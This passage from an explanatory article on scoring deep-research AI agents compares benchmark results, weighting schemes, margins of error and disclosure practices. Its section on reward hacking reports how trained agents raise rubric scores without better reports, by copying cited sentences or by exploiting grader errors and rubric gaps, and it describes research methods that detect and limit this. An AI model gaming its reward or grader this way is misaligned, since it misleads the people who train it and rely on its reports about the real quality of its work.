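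The evaluator can also publish the separate scores as a profile, without a total. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang and colleagues suggest a cautious way to rank agents from such a profile, once both completeness and the soundness of arguments can be measured reliably. One agent ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Neither A nor B ranks above the other by this rule, so the reader has to decide which strengths matter. It would be sensible for the council to set a minimum for factual accuracy before anyone sees the scores, then publish profiles of the agents that pass.

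The choice of weights does not always matter. Huang and colleagues varied the settings of their formulas for breadth and depth in *DRBench Pro* and compared all 120 pairs of agents. Under each setting, at most two of the pairs whose scores differed by more than half a point changed order.

### A close race in November 2026

*CompareDR* gives some of the newest results for research agents sold as complete products. These are four of its nine systems:

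| System | Responsiveness | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 93.07 | 86.09 | 74.83 | 73.74 | 72.35 | 83.08 |
| LongCat | 93.59 | 83.60 | 82.64 | 78.79 | 66.61 | 82.62 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 90.88 | 76.55 | 70.19 | 67.04 | 74.52 | 78.86 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 86.74 | 69.58 | 52.03 | 57.61 | 45.33 | 66.93 |

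Responsiveness, which measures whether a report does what the task requires, and evidence each have 30% of the weight, and readability has 20%. Reasoning and synthesis share the other 20% because the researchers treat them as two halves of one quality, insight. If all five columns had equal weight, LongCat would lead ChatGPT by 81.0 to 80.0. The order of the top two therefore depends on whether reasoning and synthesis count as one quality or two, and either choice is reasonable.

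The stated weights also differ from each quality's actual influence on the ranking. Responsiveness has 30% of the weight, but its scores range only from 70.18 to 93.59 across the nine systems, so it can separate the best from the worst by 7.0 points. Readability has a smaller weight but can separate them by 12.4 points, because its scores range from 12.44 to 74.52.

These totals depend partly on the other systems in the test. For every quality except responsiveness, the evaluator compares each report with the other eight on the same question. Adding a strong system could therefore lower ChatGPT's score even if its reports stayed the same. The ranking also depends on the grader. On 20 of the 40 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of GPT-5.5, the main grader. Most of the researchers behind *CompareDR* also worked on LongCat, which makes ChatGPT's first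 place more credible than a narrow win for LongCat would have been.

### Reading LongCat's three scores

In September 2026, the LongCat team compared its agent with the research products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the results from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*:

| Benchmark | LongCat | Best of the three products | Lead | What the score measures | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
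| DeepResearch Bench | 55.25 | ChatGPT, 54.95 | 0.30 | Quality relative to a reference report, where 50 means equal | GPT-5.5 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.35 | Claude, 48.18 | 3.17 | Share of criteria met | GPT-5.5 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.83 | ChatGPT, 74.21 | 5.62 | Weighted points earned, less penalties | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The three scores are on different scales, so the leads are not comparable, and LongCat's higher number on ResearchRubrics does not mean that it did better there than on the other two. On DeepResearch Bench, a lead of 0.30 points means that LongCat's reports scored about 1.2% higher than ChatGPT's before the comparison with the reference.

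The team also averages these scores with a fourth from its in-house test, and warns that the scales differ. The four agents are 5.0 points apart on DeepResearch Bench but 34.1 points apart on the in-house test, so the in-house test has far more influence on the average. ChatGPT leads Claude by 4.2 points when that test is included and by 0.6 when it is left out.

Comparisons with earlier scores can mislead as well. Gemini's agent has probably improved on ResearchRubrics, even though its reported score fell from 67.7% in 2025 to 64.9% in the LongCat team's test of a newer version. The 2025 figure includes partial credit, which the LongCat team didn't give. Without partial credit, the 2025 score was 61.5%. On DeepResearch Bench, the 2025 version of Gemini's agent scored 48.88 in the original paper and 49.98 on the leaderboard that uses GPT-5.5 as the grader, a difference more than three times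 LongCat's lead over ChatGPT.

The LongCat team states that it has not shown its leads to be statistically significant. Scores vary widely from question to question. On DeepResearch Bench II, LongCat scored 89.29 on a question about managing investment portfolios and 11.43 on one about generative AI and jobs, where its very long report left out studies that the criteria required. With such variation, a few unusual questions can noticeably shift an average.

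The agents' averages do not all cover the same questions. The team left out reports without a completed grade. On ResearchRubrics, it scored ChatGPT and Gemini only on the questions both had finished, while LongCat's score covers all 101. Claude's total on that benchmark came from an outside source, and the team could not check it question by question.

Score differences can also come from the grader alone. When the team studied how editing affected a report on hydroforming, a way of shaping metal, most of the facts that earned new credit were already in the unedited draft.

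The 0.30-point lead is best read as a tie. The other two leads are more promising, but they need to be tested on matched questions with a margin of error. "Highest" refers only to the four agents in this comparison. On September 14, two entries on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard scored higher than LongCat, at 55.99 and 55.78.

The separate scores are more useful to a buyer than the totals. On ResearchRubrics, LongCat scored 78.92 for synthesis, while the next best agent scored 70.29. But LongCat scored 66.27 for following instructions, and ChatGPT scored 74.47. If the council needs a report in a fixed format, ChatGPT might be the better choice.

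An average can even hide opposite results. The team had a model judge whether three rounds of editing made LongCat's reports easier to read, on a scale where 50 means no preference and higher scores favor editing. The average was 53.96, but the score was 62.5 on the ResearchRubrics questions and 45.4 on those from DeepResearch Bench II, where the judge tended to prefer the unedited drafts.

### Which leads are real?

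*RubricAtlas* gives a margin for every score. The table shows how completely ten agents answered the same 98 financial research tasks. Wang and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random in repeated trials, and an agent's likely rank is the range its rank fell into in 95% of them.

| Agent | Score, DeepSeek as grader | Likely rank | Common questions | Less common questions | Score, GPT as grader |
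|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 ± 4.3 | 1–2 | 67.1 | 54.2 | 50.6 ± 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 ± 4.1 | 1–6 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 49.6 ± 3.9 |
| Mimo-V2.6-Pro | 57.0 ± 4.3 | 2–7 | 65.8 | 51.1 | 48.1 ± 4.0 |
| Mimo-V2.6-Flash | 57.0 ± 4.6 | 2–7 | 65.5 | 51.8 | 48.3 ± 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5 ± 4.3 | 2–7 | 66.1 | 50.4 | 47.5 ± 4.2 |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 56.0 ± 4.5 | 2–7 | 64.6 | 49.9 | 47.8 ± 4.1 |
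| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 ± 4.3 | 3–7 | 67.3 | 47.8 | 47.6 ± 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 ± 4.3 | 8–10 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 ± 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.9 ± 3.8 | 8–10 | 59.4 | 43.1 | 43.6 ± 3.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.4 ± 4.1 | 8–10 | 60.9 | 41.7 | 42.2 ± 3.7 |

Two agents' ranges can overlap even when one probably ranks above the other. Doubao's range reaches down to 51.2 and Kimi's up to 54.8, but Doubao likely ranks third to seventh and Kimi eighth to tenth. Every agent answered the same tasks, and a hard task tends to lower all their scores together. This makes each average uncertain but affects the gap between two agents much less.

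Comparing two agents therefore requires the margin of error on the gap between their scores. Claude led GLM by 2.0 points, with a 95% range from −0.7 to 4.7, which includes zero. The margin is 2.7 points because the agents share tasks; if the errors in the two scores were independent, it would be about 5.9. With GPT as the grader, the lead was 1.0 point, with a range from −1.4 to 3.4.

Claude also came first in 92% of the redrawn task sets with DeepSeek as the grader and 84% with GPT. Claude is therefore the best guess for first place, but this isn't certain. The table supports the broader conclusion that the bottom three agents wrote less complete reports than the other seven.

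The total also doesn't show how scores differ between common and less common questions, which have separate columns. Doubao was within 0.1 points of the best score on the common questions but came seventh overall because it did much worse on the less common ones. A user who needs only the standard analyses has little reason to prefer Claude to Doubao.

Running the agents again could also change close results. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 research and answer the same questions twice, each question's two scores differed by an average of 9.8 points on ResearchQA and 17.1 on HealthBench. Grading the same answers twice changed the overall averages by less than 0.3 points. If two agents' reports on a 98-question benchmark varied as much as the ResearchQA answers, the gap between their averages would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points from this variation alone. One run per question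 is therefore not enough to confirm a lead of a point or two.

### An average over subjects

An agent that ranks high overall may be a poor choice for a particular subject. In *DRBench Pro*, Grok 4.5 came second overall but eleventh of 16 agents on transportation, the field closest to the bus report, with a score of 36.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol came fifth overall but second on transportation, with 49.1%. Claude Opus 5 came first overall and led in 23 of the 24 fields, so its overall rank is a fair guide to its rank in individual fields. Its coverage varied by field, from 45.2% on industrial topics to 67.9% on software development.

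Each field has only six questions, so the exact rankings are uncertain. A council could use the transportation scores to decide which agents to try, then test those agents on questions about its own city.

*DRBench Pro* measured only coverage and ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, using the model's built-in web search. *CompareDR* gave weight to evidence and readability and ranked Anthropic's research product fourth. Because the tests differed in these ways, the two results don't necessarily conflict, and neither shows which system is best in general.

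### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use report scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. An agent can then learn to raise its score without improving its reports, a problem known as reward hacking.

An agent can easily raise its citation precision by copying sentences word for word from the pages it cites, since a page always supports a sentence copied from it. For example, the agent could paste the manufacturer's 9-year payback estimate into the bus report, cite it correctly and never compare it with the transit agency's figure of 14 years.

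Shao and colleagues discouraged such copying when they trained DR Tulu. Each question starts with a set of criteria, based on a web search, that stays in use throughout training. At every training step, a language model reads several of the agent's answers to a question and writes new criteria. Some reward useful content that the existing criteria missed, and others penalize bad habits that the answers share, such as copying. The system then drops any new criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores vary most.

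Without the changing criteria, average benchmark scores were up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. This comparison removed all the changing criteria at once, so it does not show how much the penalties for copying helped.

DR Tulu's training also included a separate reward for citations. Turning it off partway through did not lower the average score, which was 61.2 with the reward off and 60.6 with it left on.

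A higher training reward did not always mean a better agent. A version trained only with reinforcement learning earned a higher reward than one that was first trained to imitate example runs and then with reinforcement learning, but it did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to score well with GPT-4.1-mini, the grader in training, while the benchmarks used other graders and criteria. They also suggest that when all of a weak model's answers are poor, the grader may choose between them on superficial features. Among versions that started from the same model, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together, so the reward is more reliable for tracking one training run than for comparing different ones.

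An agent can exploit mistakes by the grader or gaps in the rubric. To detect the first problem, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger grader from another model family to mark the same answers as the training grader every 20 steps. If the training grader increasingly passes criteria that the stronger one rejects, the agent is probably learning to exploit the training grader's mistakes. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases so that they can see when an agent begins to exploit them.

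A better grader cannot fix a gap in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong graders preferred the trained version of a model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalized wordiness, factual errors or irrelevance. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

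The formula for combining scores also matters in training. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, half of the reward comes from the rubric and the rest from format, citations and the use of search. A report that met none of the rubric's criteria could still earn half the reward.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, multiply instead of adding:

reward = accuracy × (1 + weighted average of the other scores)

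The reward is zero if accuracy is zero. For agents A and B from the first example, with completeness and synthesis weighted equally, the rewards would be 0.70 × 1.65 = 1.16 and 0.95 × 1.625 = 1.54. The formula strongly favors the more accurate agent without an all-or-nothing accuracy threshold, though it still depends on how well the grader can judge accuracy.

### What a published score should disclose

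A reader should be able to find the following next to any report score:

- The exact product and model, its settings, and the dates when it wrote the reports. ChatGPT's research product ran on GPT-5.6 Sol in the LongCat team's test and on GPT-6 in *CompareDR*.
- The number of questions, their subjects and languages, and how the evaluator counted missing or failed reports.
- Who wrote the criteria and from what sources, with the weights, penalties and rules for partial credit.
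- The grader's model, version, settings and instructions, whether it could search the web, and whether it is related to any of the agents.
- Separate scores for completeness, factual accuracy, citations and synthesis, as far as the benchmark measures them. If there is a total, its formula and the effect of other reasonable weights on the ranking.
- The number of runs per question and a margin for the gap between agents, with a statement of which sources of error the margin includes.
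- How often the scores match experts' choices between agents of similar quality, and how often the experts agree with each other.
- Whether the agents could find the source reports or grading criteria online.
- Whether the developer used the benchmark's questions, criteria or grader to train the agent or to choose between versions of it.
- Who built and paid for the evaluation, and which of the agents they sell.
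- The reports themselves and the grader's individual verdicts, so that other people can check them or grade the reports again.
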